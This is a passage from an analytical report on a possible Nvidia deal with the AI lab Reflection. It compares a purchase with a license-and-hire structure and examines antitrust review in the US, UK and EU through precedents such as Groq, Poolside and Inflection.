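This conflict also exists without Reflection. Nvidia says it is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models. Developers can also publish weights on their own websites or other platforms, though they would lose much of the audience. Buying Reflection would make the conflict more serious mainly because its coding models are better than Nvidia's, so favoring them would win over more users.

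The timing may matter more than any of this. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US agencies may examine a series of acquisitions as a whole. Reflection would follow Groq, Poolside and Hugging Face within little more than a year. Poolside also develops open-weight models. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* describes Nvidia's arrangement with Poolside as a $6 billion "structured agreement". If Nvidia signed with Reflection before the Hugging Face review ended, officials could reasonably ask for more time on both. Nvidia could avoid this by waiting until the Hugging Face deal closed, which might not happen until June 2027.

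Politics could help or hurt the deal. Asked about Hugging Face, the Justice Department said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI, and the administration reportedly wants Reflection to succeed. But in November the top Democrats on two congressional committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Officials might now be more careful to avoid appearing to favor Nvidia.

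Based on the public evidence, the government would have fairly good reason to investigate the purchase at length but a weak case for blocking it. Reflection is small, its models are replaceable, and most of the conflicts of interest already exist. A settlement over chip supply and confidential information looks more likely than a lawsuit, unless documents reveal a plan to disadvantage other labs.

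### What Nvidia would gain and risk

A purchase would give Nvidia all of Reflection's unpublished assets and control over what Reflection publishes next. Reflection would have no other shareholders to object, and a completed merger review would make a later challenge less likely.

The main drawback is delay. Until the waiting period ended, Nvidia could continue as an investor and supplier but could not direct Reflection's work. Violations carry fines of more than $50,000 a day. Reflection's next model, expected in early 2027, would probably come out before Nvidia had any say over its release. Staff might also leave during a long review, and some customers might wait to see who would own the company.

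Nvidia would probably have to compensate Reflection if regulators stopped the deal. When Nvidia's purchase of Arm failed, SoftBank kept a deposit of about 3% of the price. The same percentage of $25 billion would be about $780 million, enough to pay for Reflection's two computing contracts for four and a half months. A second request would also require Nvidia to hand over internal documents about its chip allocations and plans for open models, which could help the Justice Department's wider investigation.

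A purchase would become public within four business days of signing, the deadline for filing a Form 8-K on a major agreement. The premerger notification is confidential, and a second request often first becomes public in the buyer's quarterly report. The EU and UK authorities publish lists of the mergers they are formally reviewing, so a listing there might be the first official sign that the slow timetable applied.

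## Licensing the technology and hiring the staff: how the deal works

A license-and-hire deal could put many of Reflection's engineers to work at Nvidia within weeks, whereas a purchase would probably take six months to a year.

Paying shareholders is harder to arrange through a license than through a purchase, in which the buyer pays them directly. The license fee goes to the company, and shareholders receive it only if the directors pay it out.

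### Nvidia's deal with Poolside

The closest precedent is Nvidia's deal with Poolside, which also develops open-weight coding models. The newsletter Newcomer broke the story on August 20, 2026, using a letter that Poolside had sent its investors. Bloomberg and The Information then confirmed it, according to Forkast. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, sets out the terms:

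1. Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive license to the "Model Factory", the software Poolside used to build its models.
2. Nvidia offers jobs to 109 of Poolside's employees.
3. Nvidia invests $1 billion in Poolside at a $12 billion pre-money valuation, which buys 7.7% of the company.
4. Poolside intends to pay the $6 billion out to its investors by the end of 2027.
5. The three founders stay and continue to run Poolside as an independent company.

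The hired engineers will work on Nemotron, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026).

The companies had agreed to this deal by August, but none of the coverage confirms that they have completed it. Poolside's letter to investors is good evidence of the terms, because the investors could sue over a false statement. The letter can't show how many of the 109 people accepted or whether Nvidia has paid.

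Poolside's founders told investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acqui-hire. But Poolside's chief executive, Eiso Kant, had recently told Latent Space, an AI newsletter and podcast, that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, himself included, had worked on the company's model. If all 109 people accept, Poolside will lose nearly all its technical staff except its founders.

Poolside made the deal after failing to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At the end of 2025 it had six weeks to raise the money, and it lost the cluster when it missed the deadline. The founders wrote that they could rival today's best models with 10,000 to 20,000 of these chips, but that next year's models would need a cluster more than ten times larger.

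Reflection has more money and working clusters, so it is under less pressure to accept a deal. But it used about 10,500 GB300s for Beam's largest training run, and Beam is still well behind the best open models. If Poolside's founders are right about next year, Reflection will soon face the same shortage.

Poolside's $12 billion valuation looks generous for a company about to lose its engineers. It is four times the previous valuation and excludes the license fee, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 杨's *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*. No other buyer of the new shares has been named, and Nvidia was negotiating a $7 billion package in which the share price mattered little. Groq's later valuation is a reason for caution, because investors valued what remained of the company at $3.5 billion about eight months after its $20 billion license, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia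 is in talks with the Korean inference chip designer Rebellions*.

### What the license would cover

Beam is free, so a license worth billions would have to cover Reflection's unpublished assets, such as its reinforcement-learning tasks and the larger model now in training.

The license would also remove most of the risk of lawsuits over rebuilt tools. Without it, engineers who rebuilt their Reflection tools at Nvidia could expose the company to claims that it had stolen trade secrets or infringed copyright. Nvidia might value this protection more than the code itself.

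Nvidia would probably want permission to publish the material too, because it releases datasets and training recipes with Nemotron. Reflection's remaining owners would have a reason to refuse, since nobody else would pay for data that Nvidia had given away. Reflection can also license its vendors' data and tasks only if their contracts allow it.

A non-exclusive license would let Reflection sell the same rights to AMD or another AI developer. But a second customer would pay much less, because the engineers who could explain the software would be at Nvidia.

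### Who has to agree

Reflection's directors would have to approve the license, but its shareholders might not get a vote. Most venture-backed US startups are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires a shareholder vote when a company sells substantially all its assets. A company that grants a non-exclusive license still owns the technology, so its lawyers could argue that the rule doesn't apply. Investors usually have more control over the payout, because startups' charters often let preferred shareholders veto dividends and share buybacks.

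If the founders planned to join Nvidia, they would have a conflict of interest, because they would be negotiating both the fee Nvidia pays Reflection and their own pay. Nvidia would care mainly about the total. Shifting money from the fee to the founders' pay would leave that total unchanged but reduce what the other shareholders receive.

Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, as both the customer and a shareholder. Palazzolo's *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* reports that Nvidia was by far the largest investor in the October 2025 round, though it avoided the title of lead investor. A careful board would leave the decision to directors with no job offer from Nvidia or other ties to it. Reflection's two known outside directors might qualify, but as venture capitalists they may put investors' interests ahead of employees'.

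Each employee can refuse Nvidia's offer. If they accept, Reflection would have to release them from any promise not to join a competitor or recruit colleagues. Customers, suppliers and employees without an offer normally have no say. Customers and suppliers can often end their contracts when a company changes owners, but in this kind of deal the owners stay the same.

### What fee would repay Reflection's investors

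The investors who entered at a $25 billion valuation put in $2.5 billion and own about 9.1% of Reflection. The fee needed to repay them depends mostly on whether their liquidation preference, the right to be repaid first, applies.

The preference might not apply. Many startups base their charters on a model from the National Venture Capital Association, an industry group. Under that model, the preference takes effect if the company is sold or grants an exclusive license to substantially all its assets. A non-exclusive license isn't one of those triggers. Reflection could then pay the same amount on every share, unless its charter differs or the investors negotiate something better.

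Tax also raises the fee, because a license fee is taxable income for the company. At the 21% US federal corporate tax rate, Reflection would keep $790 million of every $1 billion.

The table assumes that Reflection pays tax on the whole fee, pays out the rest, and covers its other bills with existing cash. The ownership figures and standard preferences are the same as in the earlier sale estimates. "Early holders" are the founders, employees and investors from before October 2025.

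| Total payout | License fee before tax | 2026 investors, with preferences | 2026 investors, equal payout per share | Early holders, with preferences | Early holders, equal payout per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.63 billion | $5.9 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.13 billion | $3.2 billion |
| $10.5 billion | $13.3 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.2 billion |
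| $15 billion | $19.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.4 billion | $9.4 billion | $10.2 billion |
| $27.5 billion | $34.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $18.8 billion | $18.8 billion |

Repaying the 2026 investors would therefore take a fee of $5.9 billion if preferences applied, or $34.8 billion if every share received the same amount. The lower fee is unrealistic because it would leave nothing for the founders and employees, whose cooperation Nvidia needs. Nvidia could buy the whole company for less than the higher fee, so that is unrealistic too.

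Poolside's price per person gives another estimate of Reflection's fee. Nvidia agreed to pay about $55 million in license fees for each of the 109 job offers. If it hired 150 people from Reflection at the same rate, the fee would be $8.3 billion, or about $6.5 billion after tax. With preferences, that could repay all the investors and leave about $2 billion for the early holders. Poolside's fee was also twice its previous valuation. Reflection's investors might prefer that comparison, but it would put their fee above $50 billion.

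A fee between $8 billion and $19 billion seems most plausible, with the 2026 investors insisting on their liquidation preference. They might accept less if they also kept shares in the remaining company and thought it had a future.

Nvidia would get some of the money back as a shareholder, including $1.25 billion of a $15 billion payout with preferences. But before that money came back, the license would cost $19 billion, $4 billion more than a purchase that paid the shareholders the same amount. Nvidia could usually deduct the fee from its taxable income over several years, recovering part of the difference.

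### Employees without a payout

Startup employees usually earn their shares over four years and receive none until they have worked there for a year. Earned shares are called vested, and employees who leave lose the rest.

This could be a serious problem at Reflection, because most of its employees have joined since the fall of 2025. On the usual terms, employees with less than a year's service at the time of a deal would have no vested shares. In January 2027, even those who joined in September 2025 would have only about a third of their shares vested.

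If Reflection pays out $10.5 billion with preferences, a fully vested grant equal to 0.02% of the company would bring in about $1.8 million. An engineer with that grant who joined in January 2026 would have vested a quarter of it by January 2027 and would receive about $440,000, while one with the same grant who joined in March 2026 would receive nothing.

Nvidia would probably give the people it hired Nvidia shares to replace what they lost. Employees without an offer would keep earning shares in a company that might have little left to sell. Reflection could protect them by vesting their shares early or setting aside part of the fee for bonuses, but investors would have to accept a smaller payout.

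### Character.AI, Windsurf and Enfabrica

Earlier deals of this kind had very different results for the employees who stayed.

| Startup and buyer | Reported price | Who moved | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Google (August 2024) | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 researchers | The company kept its chatbot app and most of its staff |
| Windsurf, Google (July 2025) | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 people in all | Cognition agreed to buy the company three days later |
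| Enfabrica, Nvidia (September 2025) | Over $900 million | The chief executive and other employees | No reported outcome |

Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters, used Google's money to buy out its investors at a reported valuation of $2.5 billion, two and a half times the previous one. The remaining employees became the main owners, and the company then relied more on other developers' models. Families who blamed its chatbots for harm to teenagers sued both Character.AI and Google, and in 2025 a federal judge let claims against Google proceed. So a buyer may face a company's legal problems even if it only licenses the technology and hires staff.

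Google paid $2.4 billion, including license fees, in its deal with Windsurf, which made a coding tool, according to Newsio (2025). About half reportedly went to investors and half to the people Google hired. Around 250 employees stayed at Windsurf, and many recent recruits initially got no payout. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, then bought the rest of the company and promised every employee a share of the proceeds. Three weeks later it laid off about 30 of them and offered the others money to leave.

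Windsurf's employees were rescued because the company still had a product, paying customers and a buyer. Reflection has a good model but far less revenue relative to its costs, so its remaining staff might have a harder time finding a buyer.

Enfabrica is the least informative case, although Nvidia was the buyer. *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Nvidia paid in cash and stock to license the chip startup's technology and hire its chief executive, Rochan Sankar. Nvidia had been an investor in Enfabrica since 2023, and it is also an investor in Reflection. How Enfabrica divided the money is not public.

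### How long the hired staff would stay

Research on ordinary acquisitions suggests that many of the people a buyer wants leave quickly. *Predictable Exodus* (2018), by J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher at the Wharton School, used US Census employment records to compare people who joined a company when it bought their startup with similar people it hired in the usual way. About 33% of the acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. Those who left were also more likely to start their own companies, some of which competed with the buyer.

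If Nvidia hired 150 people from Reflection, these rates would mean about 50 departures in the first year instead of 18. At Poolside's price of $55 million per job offer, Nvidia would have paid $2.75 billion for the 50 who left.

The real number would probably be lower. Kim reasons that acquired workers didn't choose their new employer and that some prefer to work at startups. In a license-and-hire deal, each person can turn down the offer, so those who join are more like ordinary hires. Nvidia could also spread their shares over several years. But AI researchers have unusually many other job offers.

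A contract can't force anyone to stay, but Nvidia could tie part of the fee to retention, for example by holding back $1 billion until 80% of the hired staff had worked there for two years. Reflection's shareholders would resist, because they would then lose money if Nvidia managed the team badly.

### Customers and unfinished contracts

Customers may lose support even though their contracts remain valid. At Poolside, research engineers worked inside customers' teams to set up its systems, according to Sacra. If those engineers move to Nvidia, the customers will lose the people who know their installations best. None of the coverage explains who will replace them.

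Beam's users could keep running the published model and pay another company for help, but customers of Asimov and Laser, Reflection's private software products, would not have that option. Organizations that sign with Reflection now could ask for the right to end their contracts, or to receive the source code, if its main engineers leave.

Reflection might also have to pay about $1.5 billion to get out of its two computing contracts. Its directors would need to keep that much in reserve, because under Delaware law they can be personally liable if they approve a payout the company can't afford. Reflection's existing cash would probably cover the reserve if the deal happened soon.

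The best solution may be for Nvidia to take over the computing contracts. The engineers it hired would need chips anyway and could keep training models on the same clusters. SpaceX and Nebius would probably have to consent, but most suppliers would rather have Nvidia as a customer than a startup that had just lost its staff.

Poolside had planned a 2-gigawatt data-center campus in Texas. In January 2026, before its deal, it spun out some of its infrastructure business into a separate company, according to Latent Space. A separate company can take on long leases and construction costs without putting the license fee at risk. Reflection might consider doing the same with its planned data center in South Korea.

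### Public signs of a license-and-hire deal

The first sign of such a deal could be an announcement, a leak or a change on someone's LinkedIn page. The Poolside deal became public through a letter to investors. Groq announced its license, the departure of some executives and a new chief executive on its website, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025).

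Staff can move to Nvidia weeks before a deal is reported. The three founders of Kumo AI, a small startup, joined Nvidia in May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported the deal on June 3. By then the founders' LinkedIn profiles listed Nvidia as their employer, but Kumo's website didn't mention the change, and Nvidia declined to comment.

Outsiders could check for similar changes at Reflection, because Beam's technical report names nearly everyone who worked on it. A few departures would mean little at a company of 230 people. If either founder moved to Nvidia, or dozens of contributors did in the same month, a license-and-hire deal would be the most likely explanation. A new chief executive at Reflection would be another strong sign, though the founders might stay after such a deal, as Poolside's did.

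Nvidia might not announce the deal in a Form 8-K, since it could argue that even $8 billion, about 11 days of its net income, was too small to require one. The payments could still appear in its regular accounts. Its report for the quarter that ended in July 2026 shows that it paid Groq $2.9 billion in six months and still owed more for the license. If Nvidia signed with Reflection in December or January, the first detailed accounts to cover the deal would be in the annual report, which should come out in late February or March 2027.

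## Whether antitrust authorities can reach a license-and-hire deal

US antitrust authorities can challenge a license-and-hire deal, but they may not hear of it until the staff have moved. Nvidia would probably not have to notify them in advance if the license were non-exclusive and it bought no shares. The deal could still be illegal, because the test for legality is separate from the test for notification. For the same reason, a company can break the notification rules even if its deal is harmless.

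A company that fails to give the government required notice of a deal faces a fine, whereas a court can undo a deal that harms competition.

### When a license has to be notified

The HSR Act covers large acquisitions of another company's "voting securities or assets". A license fee of several billion dollars is easily large enough, so the duty to notify depends on whether Nvidia would be acquiring assets.

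The FTC's staff have long treated an exclusive license as an asset. If Reflection gave Nvidia an exclusive license to its training software, nobody else could use it, including Reflection. The FTC has not counted a non-exclusive license as an acquisition, because the owner can still use the technology. Hiring doesn't count either, because a company does not own its employees. Lawyers have generally treated a deal that combines the two as exempt because each part is exempt on its own. Nvidia did not submit the Groq deal for review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia's acqui-hire of Groq*, which cites Bloomberg.

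Some additional terms could bring a deal with Reflection under the Act:

- Reflection might promise not to license the technology to anyone else, or give Nvidia a veto over other licenses. The license would then be exclusive in practice.
- Nvidia might take over customer contracts, equipment or datasets. If it took over Reflection's computing contracts, those could count too, although a contract at the market price may have little value as an asset.
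- Nvidia might buy voting shares at the same time, as it agreed to do at Poolside. There is an exemption for passive investors with up to 10%, but a buyer that is also hiring the company's engineers would struggle to call itself passive.

A license that let Nvidia publish Reflection's data and training methods would be a harder case, because it could be formally non-exclusive and still leave Reflection with nothing to sell to a second customer.

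The FTC could also change its rules to require companies to report AI licenses that come with staff. In 2013 it required drug companies to notify it when they acquire "all commercially significant rights" to a patent, even if the seller keeps some rights, such as the right to manufacture. An appeals court upheld that rule in 2015. A similar rule for AI would need the Justice Department's agreement and a period of public comment, so it would probably come too late for a deal signed this winter.

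### The rule against avoiding a filing

Under an FTC rule, 16 CFR 801.90, officials must disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify, and apply the HSR Act to the substance of the deal.

Elizabeth Warren and other senators rely on this rule in their letters about license-and-hire deals, but their quotation makes it look broader than it is. They substitute "[antitrust law]" where the rule refers to the requirements of "the act", meaning the HSR Act. The rule can therefore require companies to notify the authorities of a deal, but it can't make the deal illegal for harming competition.

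The government would have to prove both that Nvidia wanted to avoid a review and that the deal was in substance an acquisition of shares or assets. The FTC's example is a joint venture that two companies set up in steps so that each step falls under an exemption. Without those steps, it is an ordinary joint venture that the companies would have had to report. If officials disregard the label on a license-and-hire deal, they may still find only a non-exclusive license and new hires rather than an acquisition.

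The government's best evidence would be a hidden restriction on other licenses, or documents showing that the companies first planned a purchase and then changed only its form. The FT predicted that a license-and-hire structure could spare Nvidia a long review. If that prediction came from the negotiators, emails may contain similar remarks, which investigators could use as evidence that the companies chose the structure to avoid one.

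### Why a deal can be illegal without a filing

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans anticompetitive acquisitions of "the whole or any part" of another company's shares or assets. It applies at any price, whether or not the companies had to notify antitrust authorities beforehand.

Courts have read "assets" in Section 7 broadly. In *United States v. Columbia Pictures* (1960), a federal court held that a company can acquire assets through a license, in that case an exclusive license for television rights to old films. The agencies' 2017 guidelines on licensing intellectual property also apply merger standards to exclusive licenses. It is much less certain whether Section 7 covers a non-exclusive license combined with mass hiring, because no court appears to have decided the question.

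If Section 7 doesn't apply, the government can still use the Sherman Act, which doesn't require an acquisition. Section 1 covers contracts, including licenses, that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 covers companies that gain or keep a monopoly by improper means. Both generally require stronger proof of harm than Section 7, which deals with probable effects.

The government faces almost no time limit for challenging an acquisition under Section 7. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against du Pont, which had bought a 23% stake in General Motors about 40 years earlier. Du Pont supplied General Motors with paint and fabrics, so the case also shows that a supplier's minority stake in a customer can break the law. But General Motors was an enormous customer, while Reflection buys a tiny share of Nvidia's chips.

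### What Nvidia and Groq agreed

Groq designs chips called language processing units for inference, the running of a trained AI model. On December 24, 2025, CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying the company for $20 billion. Groq then announced a non-exclusive license, and a source close to the matter told the news agency AFP that no sale had taken place (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq talent grab*, 2025). *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal looks a lot like an acquisition* (Jacobs) reports that Nvidia also said within hours that it had not bought Groq.

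The $20 billion figure came from Alex Davis, the head of an investment firm that had backed Groq, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). Later reports often give $17 billion instead. The best explanation comes from shareholders suing over the deal, who allege that Nvidia paid Groq about $17 billion for the license and gave some executives and employees about $3 billion in Nvidia stock, according to Kwon's *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실* (2026), which draws on CNBC and the FT. If so, $17 billion covers the license and $20 billion the whole package, which fits the other reports.

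Groq's president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia along with Jonathan Ross. Kwon estimates that about 150 to 200 engineers also went. Paul Hastings, the law firm that advised Groq, writes that these people joined "as part of this agreement" to help develop the licensed technology. That wording makes it harder to argue that the license and the hiring were unrelated.

Groq remained independent, kept its cloud business and ownership of its technology, and Simon Edwards became chief executive. By September 2026 it was raising $650 million to rebuild, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that Groq now plans to install Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, which use technology Groq developed. Groq, which used to compete with Nvidia in inference chips,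 has become at least partly its customer.

Reports conflict on the value of the remaining company. The Next Web's article on the inquiry says Groq was valued at $3.5 billion before the deal, but its article on the chip designer Rebellions places that valuation after it. The later date is more likely, because Groq had raised money at a $6.9 billion valuation in September 2025. If so, the license and the departures roughly halved Groq's value, although its shareholders were also due a large payout.

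### The shareholders' lawsuit

Two former Groq engineers, Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, sued in Delaware on October 2, 2026. They argue that Groq's directors gave its technology and engineers to Nvidia without a shareholder vote or a process designed to get the best price, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. Groq says the suit is baseless and that the deal brought substantial value to investors and employees.

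It is not clear whether Nvidia is a defendant. Kwon reports that it is, whereas Law360 mentions only Groq's directors and a former officer.

The suit is about duties to shareholders, not competition, but it could help antitrust investigators. The plaintiffs claim that Nvidia took the core of the company and left a shell, which is close to what the government would need to prove under rule 801.90. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand drafts and emails about why the companies chose a license.

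Tax could be part of that evidence. The plaintiffs complain that the license fee created a tax bill for Groq. At the 21% federal rate, tax on $17 billion would be about $3.6 billion before deductions. A purchase of Groq's shares would not have created that bill, so the companies presumably saw some large advantage in a license. That advantage could have been avoiding a review, but it could also have been speed, freedom to choose which employees to hire, or protection from Groq's old debts and legal claims. Nvidia's own tax deduction for the fee could also offset much of the companies' combined cost.

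### The senators' letters

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked the Justice Department and the FTC on February 4, 2026 to examine what they call reverse acqui-hires, and to block or reverse any that break the law. In their letter, published by Warren's office (2026), they describe the Groq deal and similar ones as "de facto mergers" and cite the agencies' merger guidelines on the serious competitive concerns that partial acquisitions can raise.

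Meta's deal with the data-labeling company Scale AI is the letter's clearest example of a company that suffered without being bought. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google, which was Scale's largest customer, and others cut ties because they saw Scale as part of a competitor. Scale laid off 200 employees within weeks.

In a March 19 letter to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, Senators Warren and Blumenthal argued that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They asked Nvidia to say by April 3 why it had not bought the company, what percentage of Groq's workforce it would hire, who would own the LPU technology, and whether other companies could still license it. No public reply from Nvidia was found.

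The argument that Nvidia's deal with Groq harmed competition starts with Nvidia's share of the market for high-end data-center GPUs, estimated at about 90%. Groq's chips offered an alternative for inference, and OpenAI had reportedly discussed using them. Those talks ended after the Nvidia deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy inference capacity from Nvidia. This suggests that the deal removed a real competitor, although OpenAI might have chosen Nvidia anyway.

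The senators also asked what would happen to Groq's partnership with the Department of Energy, which Groq had announced six days before the license. Reflection has an agreement with the same department, so the same question would arise if Nvidia hired Reflection's engineers.

### The Justice Department inquiry

The Justice Department opened an inquiry into Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq soon after it was announced, the New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters summarized that report on September 9 in *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

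The department had sent Nvidia a "formal demand" for information, as Méndez calls it in an earlier version of the Reuters story. This was probably a civil investigative demand, which the department can use whether or not a company has filed a premerger notification. Unlike a second request, it does not stop a deal from closing. The demand shows that the inquiry had gone beyond informal questions.

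Nvidia publicly defended the Groq deal by saying it rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. The Next Web points out that Nvidia was defending the deal's result without explaining its structure. Based on its statements in December 2025, Nvidia would probably argue legally that the license is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists, and that Nvidia did not buy it.

No lawsuit, settlement or end to the inquiry had been reported by early December 2026. Such investigations often take more than a year.

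FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also said on January 16, 2026 that the agency would review acqui-hires, but his statement did not create a rule requiring companies to file. US agencies had already looked at Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI, and none of those inquiries is publicly known to have led to a lawsuit. This record suggests that Nvidia should expect questions about a Reflection deal, but not necessarily a lawsuit.

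### How small the fine would be

The maximum civil penalty for breaking the HSR Act is $53,088 a day, at the rate the FTC set in January 2025. The count normally starts when the deal closes and continues until the company has filed and waited out the review period. A small inflation adjustment would not change these results:

| Length of violation | Maximum fine | Share of a $17 billion license fee |
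|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $1.6 million | 0.01% |
| 1 year | $19.4 million | 0.11% |
| 5 years | $96.9 million | 0.57% |

A year's fine would be $19.4 million, which Nvidia earns in about 39 minutes at its latest quarter's rate of net income. Groq could be fined separately, but that would only double the total. If a Reflection license cost $8 billion to $19 billion, a year's fine would be 0.10% to 0.24% of that.

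The fine is also small compared with what a company might gain by skipping the review. If having Groq's engineers and technology a year earlier were worth 5% of the license fee to Nvidia, or $850 million, the maximum fine would take 44 years to reach that amount. The 5% is invented, but even a tenth of that gain, $85 million, would be more than four times the maximum fine for a year.

Fines are often below the maximum. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million for taking control of a business before the waiting period ended, which the FTC called a record for that offense.

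In a settlement, the department might also insist that Nvidia give notice of future license-and-hire deals and wait before closing them. Nvidia has used this structure at Enfabrica, Groq and Poolside within a year, so losing the speed advantage would matter far more to it than $19 million. The department could also use what it learned in its review of the Hugging Face purchase.

### Why a court would probably not undo the deal

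The Times reported that the Justice Department was unlikely to try to unwind the Groq deal. The reported inquiry focuses on the deal's structure, and a missed filing usually leads to a fine. The government would probably have to prove that the deal harmed competition to get it undone.

Even then, a court could undo little of the deal. American courts don't order people to work for a particular employer, so the engineers could stay at Nvidia or go to a third company. They would also remember what they had learned. Nvidia announced a processor based on Groq's technology in March 2026, less than three months after the deal. Canceling the license would take that product away from customers, and Groq might have to repay money it had already given to shareholders or paid in tax.

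A court could more easily order Nvidia to license the improved technology to competitors, or to release former Groq employees from any contract terms that discourage them from leaving. These orders might help other chip designers, but they wouldn't restore Groq as it was in 2025.

The same problems would arise at Reflection, perhaps sooner. A chip takes years to design, whereas Reflection trained Beam in about two months. By the time a court ruled, the engineers might have trained several generations of Nemotron, and Nvidia would probably have published the weights. The government would therefore need to act before the staff moved, but it might not learn of the deal in time without a filing.

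### How European authorities treated Microsoft and Inflection

European authorities have been more willing to call such deals mergers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, the developer of the Pi chatbot, and agreed to pay the company about $650 million for access to its models. Three authorities examined the deal.

| Authority | Did it consider the deal a merger? | What happened |
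|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Yes. The team, its know-how and the license together made up a business | Approved in September 2024, because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter |
| German Federal Cartel Office | Yes. Microsoft had in effect acquired Inflection's main assets | No jurisdiction, because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany (November 2024) |
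| European Commission | Yes. The agreements caused a lasting structural change in the market | Took no decision, because seven member states withdrew their referral requests in September 2024 |

The member states withdrew because of the EU court's ruling on referrals that same month.

The Commission had already considered the license and the hiring together and concluded that they amounted to a merger. The decisions therefore contradict part of The Next Web's analysis, which suggests that EU merger rules may not cover such a deal because neither step counts as a merger by itself. The gap in the Commission's powers arose because Inflection had a small presence in Europe, not because of the deal's structure.

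If Italy considered a Reflection deal a merger under its own law, it could try to refer the deal to the European Commission, as it did with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. Germany would have to decide, as it did in 2024, whether the startup does enough business there for its merger rules to apply.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the authority most likely to review a license-and-hire deal with Reflection. Nvidia probably meets a UK jurisdiction test that took effect in January 2025 and is aimed at large companies that buy small ones. In January 2026 the government began consulting on ways to make the CMA's jurisdiction more predictable, which could narrow its discretion. Companies do not have to notify the CMA of a deal, but it can investigate after the deal closes and order the businesses to stay separate while it does. It would struggle to enforce such an order once the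 engineers had changed jobs.

A license-and-hire deal might let Nvidia avoid a US filing, but the UK's CMA could still review it. The outcome for Inflection suggests that the CMA would probably approve the deal, since Beam has many competitors.

### The case for leaving such deals alone

Antitrust law usually protects people's freedom to change jobs. California, where many AI engineers work, bans nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The Justice Department has prosecuted employers for agreeing not to hire each other's staff. If hiring a team could count as a merger, large companies might avoid making offers to several people from one startup, and those people would lose bargaining power.

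Licensing also has benefits. The agencies' 2017 guidelines describe it as generally good for competition because it lets more companies use an invention. Nvidia can manufacture and sell Groq's technology on a scale that Groq could not have reached alone. Under a deal with Reflection, Nvidia might publish datasets and training methods that the startup has kept private, so that other developers could use them.

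Investors need ways to get their money back, or they will fund fewer startups. Poolside was short of money. If it had needed to wait a year for approval, its engineers might have left and its investors might have recovered much less.

These are good reasons to allow many of these deals, but weaker reasons to exempt them from notification. An ordinary filing would cost Nvidia little and would usually delay a harmless deal by about a month. The argument about investors is also incomplete, because the Groq plaintiffs were shareholders too and say the structure cost them money.

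ProMarket, a publication on competition policy at the University of Chicago, judged government intervention in the Groq deal unlikely, but argued that Nvidia should have to explain why a simple non-exclusive license was not enough. The likely reason is that the technology is hard to use without the people who built it. That explanation weakens Nvidia's defense, because Groq's right to license the same technology to others would then also be worth much less once those people have left.

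### How the tests would apply to Reflection

Nvidia could design a deal with Reflection that looked like ordinary hiring and licensing, or one close to a purchase. Whether antitrust authorities could reach the deal would depend more on its terms than on what it was called.

| Feature | More like an ordinary license | More like an acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hired | 20 or 30 of about 230 employees, with the founders staying | 150 employees, or 65% of the staff, including most of the people who trained Beam |
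| License | Reflection can sell the same rights and still has engineers to support them | Nvidia can veto other licenses or publish the private material |
| Next model | Reflection finishes it and decides whether to publish it | Nvidia finishes it, or Reflection cancels it |
| Remaining company | Continues to train models and compete with Nemotron | Supports existing customers and pays out the fee |

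A deal like Poolside's would mostly fit the right-hand column. It would be Nvidia's fourth of this kind since September 2025, and that pattern could help the government argue that Nvidia chooses the structure to avoid reviews. Nvidia could answer that it uses the structure because it works, but it would have more trouble presenting each deal as a response to one startup's circumstances.

If AMD or Mistral couldn't buy the same software and get enough help to run it, that would suggest the license was exclusive in practice and strengthen the government's case that Nvidia had acquired a business. However, US law does not clearly treat a license as exclusive just because the software's owner has lost the staff to support it.

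Nvidia's existing stake, probably 9% to 12%, would help the government because Section 7 clearly covers shares. The Justice Department could challenge the shareholding and the license together instead of relying entirely on the claim that a non-exclusive license is an asset. The law exempts shares that a company buys solely as an investment and doesn't use to reduce competition. There is no evidence that Nvidia has used its position as a shareholder to arrange the transfer of Reflection's staff, but if it had, it could hardly rely on that exemption.

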